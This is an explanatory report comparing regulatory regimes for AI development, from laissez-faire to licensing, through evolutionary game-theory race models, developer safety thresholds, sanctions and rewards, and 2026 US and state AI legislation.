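# Comparing regulatory regimes for AI across different levels of technology risk

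## What do these models compare, and what do they mean by risk?

A government facing a potentially dangerous technology can leave its developers alone, trust them to police themselves, let victims sue, fine harmful conduct, or require official approval before release. Economists and game theorists have built formal models to work out which of these regimes serves society best and how the answer changes as the technology becomes more dangerous. Each model is a small set of equations. The modeler specifies what developers can do, what they earn from each choice and what harm may follow, then derives how they will behave under each set of rules. Many of the recent models concern artificial intelligence (AI), where companies compete to build more capable systems and safety work takes time.

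Rules that are too weak can let someone release an AI system that causes a disaster, while rules that are too strict can deny people the system's benefits. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that American politicians argued over this in September 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

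A simple example shows how both the senators and the Speaker can have a point. Suppose a new system is worth 10 to society if it turns out harmless and does 40 worth of harm if it doesn't. If the probability of harm is h, the system's expected value is 10(1 − h) − 40h, or 10 − 50h, which is positive as long as h is below 0.2. A regulator who bans the system at h = 0.1 gives up an expected gain of 5. This is over-regulation, which means suppressing risk-taking whose expected benefit to society exceeds its expected harm. A regulator who permits the system at h = 0.4 accepts an expected loss of 10. The senators and the Speaker could agree on all of this and still disagree about how likely harm is, how large it would be, and what developers would do under each rule. The models mainly address what developers would do.

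### Five regimes

The regimes differ in who acts, when, and on what information.

| Regime | Who acts | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | The developer alone | Whenever it pays | Its own estimate of profit, and of any loss it would suffer itself |
| Self-regulation | Developers, singly or together | Before and during development | Their own tests, plus whatever they let outsiders see |
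| Liability | Victims and courts | After harm | The harm, its cause and, under some rules, how careful the developer was |
| Penalty regime | A public authority | After the developer has acted | Evidence that the conduct was harmful |
| Licensing | A public authority | Before the developer acts | Tests and forecasts, often inconclusive |

Much of the trade-off comes from timing. A court that rules after an accident knows far more than an official who rules before release, but the court can no longer prevent the accident. Licensing therefore also needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A lenient regulator permits release in that case, while a strict one refuses it.

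Pure laissez-faire is hard to find, because general laws on fraud and injury apply to everybody. American federal policy on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, came close to it at the end of 2026. The many safety measures that the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed that November, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), were bills and outlines. A Republican objection had already blocked one such bill, from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Another, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was still rewriting it on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

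The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the obvious example of self-regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of oversight, including internal controls, a team that checks those controls and an independent outside evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* identifies the fourth layer as a board committee that receives the reports, and adds that the text names no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The signatories face no legal penalty for breaking the accord. In Krishnan (2026), *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, Senator Blumenthal objected that companies under only a moral obligation can abandon it whenever they choose. A later section examines the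 evidence on whether companies keep such promises.

Under existing tort law, people who are injured can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Hawley wants to extend this liability to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". But his plan is narrower. It would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly, so a victim would have to prove recklessness as well as damage. Krishnan calls Hawley's position strict developer liability, but in legal usage strict liability means paying without any proof of carelessness. In the simplest models, liability is strict in this sense, and the developer pays whenever harm occurs. In November, Hawley's bill, which he sponsors with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy,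 was still a proposal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has carried penalties since 1 January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The fines are for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, so a company that discloses everything would not be fined under the act merely for causing a disaster. The models usually assume a fine for harmful conduct itself. The European Union's AI Act is closer to that, since it ties duties to how a system is used and sets fines for banned uses of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is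 higher. New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, which the September version of the FRONTIER Act would have moved to the federal level (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

China already has a system of prior permission. Providers of public generative AI services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* counts 796 completed filings by the end of February 2026. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a vendor's guide, gives 988 by the end of June. The regulator may take down services that have not filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The requirement is triggered by a service's potential influence over the public, whereas most models for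 regulating AI focus on catastrophic accidents.

The nearest American equivalent is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in Congress. It would bar anyone from deploying a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations unless the developer joined a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over code, training data and model weights on request. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a system must meet, and a developer whose system tests badly would receive a report and could still release it. Developers would therefore earn permission to deploy by taking part in the programme, which is less than what an economist means by licensing. The bill had not reached a vote by mid-September 2026, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January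 2027.

Some proposals go further than strict licensing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has review procedures in place. Other proposals mix regimes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft, discussed by Senate negotiators, that combines a duty of care for AI firms with a power to block unsafe AI models. The models in this section separate the parts of such packages to show how each affects a developer's incentives.

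### Four meanings of risk

Technology risk means how likely a technology is to cause harm and how large the harm would be. In the models, "risk" refers to four different quantities, and a result that holds for one may not hold for another.

In the economic model of fines and licensing, risk is h, the probability that an innovation is harmful. The innovation is either harmful or harmless before anyone acts, but neither the developer nor the regulator initially knows which. If it does harm, the public bears the loss, except for any part that a fine or a court shifts to the developer.

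In the AI race model, companies choose between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development. Its central quantity is a different one, p_r, the probability that unsafe development ends in disaster. In the basic version, a disaster makes the unsafe developer lose what it has gained. Developers therefore have a reason to be careful even without a regulator, which they would lack if they expected the damage to fall on someone else, however high h was.

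The size of a possible catastrophe also matters, because a developer cannot be made to pay more than it owns. Economists call this the problem of limited liability. A 10% chance of causing damage of 10 and a 1% chance of causing damage of 100 both have an expected harm of 1. But a company with assets of 10 would pay in full for the smaller accident and only a tenth of the larger one, so its expected bill would be 1 for the smaller and 0.1 for the larger. Victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, extends the point to existential harm. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if money can repair the harm afterwards, so the article concludes that only regulation before the fact will work. The conclusion follows for harms of that size, but it doesn't establish how likely they are.

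Uncertainty about any of these quantities is a risk of its own. If the system worth 10 or −40 is equally likely to have an h of 0 or 0.3, the average h is 0.15, so a regulator who must decide at once should permit it, for an expected gain of 2.5. If a test could first reveal the true value, the regulator would permit the safe version (a gain of 10) and refuse the dangerous one (a gain of 0), for an average of 5. The test is therefore worth 2.5, but it would be worth nothing if everybody already knew that h was exactly 0.15. The public bears the loss when uncertainty leads the regulator to approve a system wrongly, while the developer and its would-be customers bear it when the regulator wrongly refuses one.

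Legislators rarely write any of these four quantities into a threshold. California's act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both start from 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure that officials can check before release. This proxy puts two equally large models in the same class even if one is far more dangerous. The bill's testing programme would address the uncertainty more directly by collecting data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". The bill's definition of those incidents ranges from loss of control over a system to a significant erosion of labour markets, and no single h could describe them all.

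### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose safe or unsafe development. Safe work is slower, so a safe developer loses most of the market to an unsafe rival. Each unsafe project exposes the public to an expected harm of 3, a number invented for illustration.

| | B develops safely | B develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **A develops safely** | A 4, B 4, public 0 (total 8) | A 1, B 6, public −3 (total 4) |
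| **A develops unsafely** | A 6, B 1, public −3 (total 4) | A 2, B 2, public −6 (total −2) |

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. If both developers start out safe and A switches to unsafe development, A gains 2, while B loses 3 and the public loses 3. A considers only its own gain. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. Here A earns more from unsafe development whether B is safe (6 instead of 4) or unsafe (2 instead of 1). The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. The social optimum is the outcome with the highest total, which here is for both to be safe. Even the developers would prefer it to the equilibrium, since each would earn 4 instead of 2. The race literature calls the range of technology risk that produces this pattern the dilemma zone.

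Regulatory regimes change the payoffs or options in this table. Full liability makes each unsafe developer pay for the 3 in harm it causes the public. This cuts its earnings from 6 to 3 or from 2 to −1, making safety the better choice in either case. Any fine above 2 has the same effect, so the fine need not equal the damage. Licensing removes the unsafe option, provided the regulator can recognise it. An unenforced promise to be safe does not change the payoffs.

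Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study conflict between animals, drops the assumption that players calculate their best reply. It models a population of developers who meet in pairs, compare earnings and tend to imitate whoever does better. A common rule sets the probability of copying another developer at 1/(1 + e^(−wΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other developer earns and w is how strongly earnings drive imitation. If w and Δ are both 1, the probability is about 73%. Developers also occasionally try something at random. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe models of this family as highly stylised, since they give up the detail of individual interactions to capture what happens to a whole population.

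Imitation matters most when there is more than one equilibrium. If we leave the public aside and an unsafe developer loses its earnings with probability 0.35, its expected payoff falls from 6 to 3.9 against a safe rival and from 2 to 1.3 against an unsafe one. A developer then does best by matching its rival, so "all safe" and "all unsafe" are both equilibria. When a share x of developers is safe, a safe developer earns 1 + 3x on average and an unsafe one earns 1.3 + 2.6x, so safety spreads only if more than three quarters of developers are already safe. If the probability of losing earnings rises to 0.4, that threshold falls to one third.

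Risk dominance reduces this to one test. A strategy risk-dominates another if it earns more against an opponent equally likely to play either. "Risk" here means the risk of misjudging one's opponent, not technology risk. At 0.35, unsafe development earns more, by 2.6 to 2.5, while at 0.4 safe development does, by 2.5 to 2.4. Many evolutionary models use risk dominance to predict behaviour because developers in a large population with rare experiments spend most of the time on the risk-dominant strategy. A change of five percentage points therefore reverses the prediction here. Han and colleagues make the general point that small changes in incentives or regulation may have large effects, and that these can depend on where the population started.

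### What a formal model can establish

A formal model shows what follows from assumptions about payoffs and how developers adapt, such as the level of risk above which safe development prevails. This is useful for testing arguments. For example, the claim that rising danger will by itself make companies careful is right if the danger falls on the careless company, but wrong if it falls entirely on bystanders. Anyone who puts that claim into a model has to specify who bears the risk.

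The exact thresholds are much less reliable. In the game above, safety becomes risk-dominant once the probability of a setback passes 0.375. If a safe developer facing an unsafe rival earns 0 instead of 1, the threshold moves to 0.5. More danger to the unsafe developer still favours safety, but the threshold depends on an assumption about market shares that nobody has measured. The true h and p_r of an actual AI system can't be derived and have to come from testing and experience, and there is little experience to draw on for catastrophes that have never happened. The social optimum also depends on a value judgement, because adding up the payoffs treats a unit of company profit and a unit of public harm as equal.

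Han and colleagues, writing about populations in which people and AI systems interact, list other features that are hard to capture in current models, including differences among the players and laws that change while the players adapt. Leaving out changes in the law is a serious omission when comparing regimes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that within the month Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state laws. A company deciding how much to spend on safety has to guess which regime will apply when its system is ready, but in most of the models, it knows in advance.

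## When do developers choose safety without any regulation?

Without a regulator, a developer works safely only if doing so earns it more. In the two-developer game above, this happened only when unsafe work put the developer's own earnings at risk. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) models this situation as a race that lasts many rounds and ends with a large prize. In the model, safe development emerges without rules mostly where a disaster is very likely. It fails to emerge over a wide range of intermediate risk, even though every developer would earn more if all were safe. The width of that range depends on the length of the race, the number of competitors and, above all, who loses when something goes wrong.

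### How the race works

Two developers compete for supremacy in some field of AI, which takes W rounds of work at speed 1. In each round, a developer chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs c and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development avoids that cost and proceeds at speed s > 1, so a developer that always chooses it finishes in W/s rounds. Whoever finishes first wins the prize B, and developers who finish together split it.

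Along the way the developers sell intermediate products. The market is worth b per round, and they share it in proportion to their speed. Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Two safe developers then earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each. A safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6, while its rival earns 1.5 × 4/2.5 = 2.4. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each. Unsafe work therefore pays more in every round, whatever the rival does. (A test of language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which a later section takes up, uses the same four payoffs.)

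A developer that makes these gains by cutting corners on safety also faces two risks. The first is exposure, which happens with probability p_fo in each round. Nobody adopts the exposed developer's product in that round, so it earns nothing and a safe rival takes the whole market, but it can still win the prize. Han and colleagues describe this as a simple form of regulation, though wary customers could have the same effect without any law. The second risk is a disaster, which is much worse. With probability p_r, a developer that has cut corners in every round loses everything it has gained, including the prize. A developer that cut corners in half the rounds runs half that risk.

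Developers in the model can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safely and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. None of these strategies depends on who is ahead, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people did respond to who was ahead.

Han and colleagues then model a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. The developers imitate more successful ones, using the rule given in the previous section, and only rarely experiment. The model predicts the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the very long run.

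### Two thresholds in a short race

In this model, a race is short when the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than the market in any one round. If B is 10,000 and W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4. We can then ignore b and c, and four entries describe a developer's average earnings per round in units of B/W.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
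| **Always safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r)/2 |

Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, so each averages 1/2 per round. A safe developer that races an unsafe one loses and gets nothing. The unsafe developer wins the whole prize in fewer rounds, which multiplies its average by s, but it keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p_r, so its expected average is s(1 − p_r). Two unsafe developers split that amount.

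The group does better if everybody is safe when 1/2 is greater than s(1 − p_r)/2. Rearranging gives the lower threshold:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

To find out what imitation selects, Han and colleagues use risk dominance. Safe development passes this test if the top row of the table adds up to more than the bottom row. That requires 1/2 to exceed (3/2)s(1 − p_r), which gives the upper threshold:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

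Conditional safety has the same upper threshold as unconditional safety. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one falls behind in the first round and then matches its rival's speed, so it narrowly loses the race and does not get the prize.

With s = 1.5, the thresholds for p_r are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers earn more if all are unsafe, and imitation leads them to be unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. Above 0.78, safety is better for the group, and imitation leads developers to choose it. The dilemma zone lies between the two thresholds. At p_r = 0.6, for example, two unsafe developers average 0.3 each, while two safe ones would average 0.5. But a developer that turns unsafe while the other stays safe gets 0.6, so the population ends up unsafe almost all the time.

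A larger speed advantage moves both thresholds up.

| Speed of unsafe development, s | Unsafe is better for developers, and selected | Dilemma zone | Safety emerges unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.70 | above 0.70 |
| 1.5 | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| 3 | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.89 | above 0.89 |

The dilemma zone has a width of 2/(3s), so it narrows as s grows. This is only limited reassurance, because most of the lost width goes to the innovation zone, where developers willingly take the risk. Even when the speed advantage is small, with s close to 1, safety emerges without regulation only above a risk of about two thirds, because a slight lead still wins the entire prize.

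The innovation zone depends on counting earnings per round. Two unsafe developers win the same B as two safe ones, only sooner. If developers cared about the total and not about when it arrived, the unsafe pair would do worse than the safe pair at any positive p_r, and the innovation zone would disappear. Counting earnings per round is a reasonable way to value a medicine that arrives early, but it is harder to defend for a prize that consists mainly of beating somebody else to it. Han and colleagues also measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so a project that enriches developers while endangering everybody else would still count as beneficial innovation.

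Exposure makes almost no difference in a short race. With W = 100 and the other values above, raising p_fo from 0 to 0.5 lowers the upper threshold only from 0.775 to 0.768, because the prize of 10,000 far outweighs the loss of half a developer's sales during the race. An authority that could take away only those sales would have almost no effect, even if it caught half of all violations.

### Why high risk produces safety

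The claim that developers choose safety on their own when the risk of disaster (p_r) is above 0.78 depends on the assumption that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's own winnings. In the short race, developers have no other reason to be careful. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster and wins the prize, so p_r has to be high enough to make the prize hardly worth pursuing.

Suppose instead that a disaster costs the unsafe developer only half of its winnings, because it has already paid out some of the money or because customers come back. Its expected winnings then fall by at most half, even when disaster is certain. At s = 1.5, they have to fall by 78% for safety to be risk-dominant, so no probability of disaster would be high enough for safety to emerge without regulation.

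Han and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the threat is greater for whoever creates the technology. This is plausible for a product that fails when its first customers use it, but less so for a system that someone steals and misuses elsewhere. They also consider harm that spreads to the other racers. A later section covers that together with harm to the public.

The risk of losing everything isn't always enough to make developers choose safety, either. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each competitor picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the winner's level is the probability of avoiding disaster. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing, but each firm still has a reason to reduce its safety slightly to improve its chance of winning, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

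Even in the zone where safety is supposed to prevail, "all unsafe" remains an equilibrium as long as p_r is below 1. In the short-race table, an unsafe developer facing an unsafe rival earns s(1 − p_r)/2, which is more than the 0 it would get by switching to safety. Safe development earns more than unsafe only once 43% of the population is safe at p_r = 0.8, or 18% at p_r = 0.9. An unsafe industry has to reach that share through chance experiments before imitation starts to favor safety.

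In the long run, this happens often enough that developers choose safety most of the time. But the calculation assumes that developers race many times and compare results after each race. An industry that races once for a decisive prize may have no chance to learn from the outcome, and if it starts out unsafe, the model gives little reason to expect it to change in time.

### Long races can produce too much caution

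In a long race, the market in each round matters more than the distant prize. A prize of B = 10,000 spread over W = 1,000,000 rounds adds only 0.01 per round, so the per-round payoffs of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 determine the outcome. Speed then helps only by winning a larger share of each round's sales.

If nobody ever exposes unsafe work, two unsafe developers average 2(1 − p_r) each and two safe ones average 1, so safety is better for the group when p_r exceeds 0.5. But an always-safe developer loses a fifth of its sales to an unsafe rival every round, and this strategy becomes risk-dominant only when p_r exceeds 0.64. A conditionally safe developer loses those sales for only one round, then develops unsafely too. By Han and colleagues' formula, conditional safety beats unsafe development when p_r exceeds c/b, which is 0.25 here.

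Between 0.25 and 0.5, the developers would earn more if they all took the risk, but imitation favours conditional safety. Han and colleagues conclude that a government should encourage risk-taking in this range, whereas it should discourage risk-taking in the dilemma zone of the short race.

For this example, however, the result comes from a questionable entry in the payoff matrix. Han and colleagues apply the disaster probability to the always-unsafe developer but not to its conditional opponent, which also cuts corners from the second round on. At p_r = 0.4, the always-unsafe developer averages 1.2 in such a match and the conditional one averages 2, for nearly the same conduct. If both carried the risk, conditional safety would become risk-dominant at 0.5 instead of 0.25. Safety also becomes better for the group at 0.5, so the excess caution would disappear.

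The result has a firmer basis when unsafe developers can be caught. With p_fo = 0.3, even the always-safe strategy is risk-dominant from p_r = 0.34 upwards, although the group would earn more from unsafe work up to p_r = 0.45. With p_fo = 0.5, always-safe development is risk-dominant at every level of p_r, although unsafe work is still better for the group up to p_r = 0.33. This happens because a safe developer takes over the whole market whenever its rival is caught. That gives developers a strong private incentive to be safe, but much of the gain is taken from the rival and adds nothing to the group's total.

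Han and colleagues therefore suggest that less monitoring could raise welfare in a long race at low risk. They also find that an intermediate level of monitoring gives the best outcome when p_r is high. Their measure of welfare includes only developers, so the advice to monitor less holds for harms that stay inside the industry. If the public bore part of the damage, it could well prefer the extra caution.

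The same level of danger can call for opposite policies, depending on how long the race lasts. At p_r = 0.4 and s = 1.5, with no exposure, a short race is in the dilemma zone and needs restraint, while a long race needs encouragement according to the published formulas. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022), writing for general readers, warned against a single rule for all AI races and thought that the races due to end soonest were the most important to regulate.

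A regulator would have to forecast which kind of race it was facing. Developers' behaviour depends on how long they expect the race to last, and *To Regulate or Not* makes the related point that belief in a race can create one even where none existed. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, adds that a regulator who knew the timescale would still have to estimate the risk and the gain from unsafe work, usually at an early stage when hardly any data exist.

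### More competitors make safety harder

With N developers in a short race, a safe developer wins something only if all the others are safe as well. One unsafe competitor is enough to take the prize. An unsafe developer, by contrast, wins in every possible group and merely shares with the other unsafe ones. Adding up the payoffs over all group compositions gives a new upper threshold:

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s)

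H_N stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. For two developers, N·H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula. For five, it is about 11.4, and with s = 1.5 the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94. With ten developers it would be 0.98. The lower threshold stays at 0.33 because the number of developers doesn't affect whether everybody would gain from safety. The dilemma zone therefore expands as the number of developers grows, until it covers nearly everything above 0.33.

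*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

In a long race, adding competitors raises the value of p_r above which safety is better for the group, because the market b stays the same size while each safe developer pays its own safety cost c. With b = 6 and no exposure, that threshold is 0.33 for two developers and 0.83 for five, who would together spend 5 of the 6 on safety. This could mean that the five firms are duplicating safety work they might share, a possibility the model leaves out, so it would be odd to conclude that society needs more risk-taking.

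### Unequal developers and networks

The models so far assume that every developer is equally likely to meet every other, but some real companies compete in many markets and others in only one. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers on networks, where each one races against its neighbours and imitates them. They left out conditional safety to keep the analysis manageable.

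Placing developers on a regular grid, with four or eight neighbours each, changed almost nothing. On scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, safe development emerged at much lower levels of risk in short races, and the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. The effect was stronger when a developer's neighbours also tended to compete with one another. In long races, scale-free networks encouraged risk-taking where it benefited developers, and occasionally where it did not.

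In short races, hubs can help safety because an unsafe hub's payoff falls once its neighbours copy it. With s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.5, in the middle of the dilemma zone, an unsafe hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 15. This is far more than any of them earns, so they copy it. Once they have all turned unsafe, the hub earns only 7.5. A safe hub benefits from being copied, and it keeps earning 10 once all 20 neighbours are safe.

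Cimpeanu and colleagues then made a few developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In the dilemma zone of a short race, this sharply increased safety among the rest but didn't remove the problem. Subsidising the permanently safe developers or speeding up their work added little. In a long race, making only the largest hub permanently safe, one developer in 1,000, was enough to turn the whole population safe in most runs, even at p_r = 0.1, where developers would have earned more from unsafe work. In a population without hubs, permanently safe developers had very little influence.

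Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that inequality among firms reduces the need for regulation and that a regulator might concentrate on a few influential companies. This inference depends on hubs being able to earn more than other developers. A developer with 20 neighbours runs 20 separate races and can win 20 prizes. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the results returned to roughly those of the grid. If the companies at the frontier of AI are all chasing one prize, having more rivals doesn't increase what a company can win. A handful of companies that all compete with each other also resembles the fully connected population more than a scale-free network. The network result probably fits the wider market for AI products better, because a large supplier there faces different competitors in different fields.

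### Firms that can watch each other and slow down

Developers in the race model pick a strategy and follow it to the end. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-maximising firms can instead change speed at any moment, from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing at full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster may rise as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

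Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. They summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising risk. They compare this hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above 1, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, but "pacing" is, meaning that the firms advance together at the speed of safety knowledge.

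Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm would earn more if both paced, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only gives up its lead. Two industries with the same technology and the same level of danger could therefore behave in opposite ways, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, so no single threshold in p_r can describe this case.

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier because a firm gains less from running ahead of it. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2. But if safety knowledge has already fallen far behind, the leading firm would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so it keeps racing even where pacing would otherwise be an equilibrium.

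In both Fudenberg and Koh's model and the race model, firms generally race when danger is low and hold back when it is high. This agreement is weaker support than it may appear, because in both models a disaster destroys the careless firm's own profits. Fudenberg and Koh also account for the delay before rivals notice a firm's progress, which the race model leaves out. If a firm can build capability internally and rivals notice only when it deploys the result, a long delay lets it gain a large lead before they can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough, so firms that would hold back if rivals could see their progress may race in secret.

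## Can voluntary commitments work better than penalties for all unsafe development?

A penalty for all unsafe work, the obvious remedy for the dilemma zone of a short race, also reaches developers in the innovation zone, where the group earns more from speed. In work on the race model, a penalty only for developers who promised to be safe and broke the promise does better at low risk and usually in the dilemma zone as well. This result depends on strong enforcement and on developers bearing the harm themselves.

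### Sanctions that slow a rival down

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added a punisher that always develops safely to the race. If its rival worked unsafely in the previous round, the punisher cuts the rival's speed from s to s − s_β, which also reduces the punisher's own speed from 1 to 1 − s_α. A speed of zero means no progress, and a negative speed means the sanction destroys earlier work.

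In practice, a company might slow a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share knowledge with it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds public criticism, customer pressure and legal penalties to the possible incentives. Companies can also slow their rivals for bad reasons, using methods such as cyber-attacks, but the model includes only sanctions by safe developers against unsafe ones.

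The sanction acts on speed because lost sales hardly matter in a short race.

Suppose first that a sanction costs both sides the same amount of speed. If that amount is at least s, both developers come to a halt and nobody wins. Measured in units of B/W, as before, the unsafe developer's average against a punisher drops from s(1 − p_r) to 0. The punisher gets none of the prize either, but two punishers who meet still finish together and average 1/2. Punishing is then risk-dominant if 1/2 is greater than s(1 − p_r)/2, so the condition is

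p_r > 1 − 1/s

This is the lower threshold from the previous section, so the sanction removes the whole dilemma zone.

Under a weaker sanction, the unsafe developer still wins, but later. With many rounds, the threshold is approximately 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_α). For s = 1.5, this becomes 1 − 1/(4.5 − 2s_α), which falls as s_α increases.

| Speed that each side loses | Punishing is risk-dominant when p_r exceeds |
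|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 or more | 0.33 |

In the third row, safety surprisingly becomes easier to sustain, even though a punisher that gives up a speed of 1 stands still while the offender continues at 0.5 and takes the prize. Han and colleagues point out that punishment in standard cooperation games helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender.

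This is again because the model counts earnings per round. The offender wins the same prize after 198 rounds instead of 67, so its average earnings fall by two thirds. If developers cared only about the size of the prize, not when it arrived, this sanction would change nothing, because it neither stops the offender altogether nor lets the punisher overtake it.

Punishers also have trouble staying in the population. When all developers are safe, those that would punish unsafe behaviour earn no more than those that wouldn't, so non-punishers can replace punishers by chance. Unsafe developers can then spread, because no punishers are left to sanction them. In the part of the dilemma zone where punishing is risk-dominant, the population cycles from safe to unsafe to punishing and back.

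### Over-regulation at low risk

Sanctions cause over-regulation when they slow the offender a lot and the punisher only a little. Suppose the offender moves at speed s = 1.5 and the punisher at 1. If a sanction slows the offender by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, their speeds fall to 0.5 and 0.7, so the punisher wins.

At p_r = 0.1, well inside the innovation zone, two unsafe developers would earn an average of 0.675 each, and two safe ones 0.5 each. But when a punisher meets an unsafe developer, the punisher earns about 0.70 on average and the unsafe developer earns almost nothing. Punishers therefore spread through an unsafe population, and once they have taken over, everyone earns 26% less than before.

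Han and colleagues found this effect for highly efficient sanctions, after which the punisher develops faster than the offender. Those same sanctions reduce unsafe development the most in the dilemma zone. Above the upper threshold, safe development prevails with or without sanctions. A regulator who knew p_r and s could avoid the problem by applying strong sanctions only in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend strong sanctions for technologies whose high risk is clear early on, such as new aircraft models and medical products.

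A sanction designed for a short race could also hold back a long one, as three of the researchers warned in The Conversation.

### Rewards for safety

A developer can also help safe rivals instead of hindering unsafe ones. In the same model, a rewarder always develops safely and raises a safe rival's speed by s_β, at a cost of s_α to its own. Lending staff or sharing knowledge could have this effect. Two rewarders help each other, so each moves at 1 + s_β − s_α. Rewarding risk-dominates unsafe development when

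p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

With s = 1.5, a reward that takes away 0.5 in speed and adds 1 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.67, and one that takes away 1.5 and adds 3 lowers it to 0.44. A reward that takes away at least as much speed as it adds does not help, but an equally inefficient sanction still can.

Rewarders rarely last, because a safe developer that accepts help without returning it does better. The help speeds it up, so it wins the race and the rewarder gets nothing. Rewarders can still displace unsafe developers before being displaced themselves by ordinary safe developers, but unsafe developers can then return.

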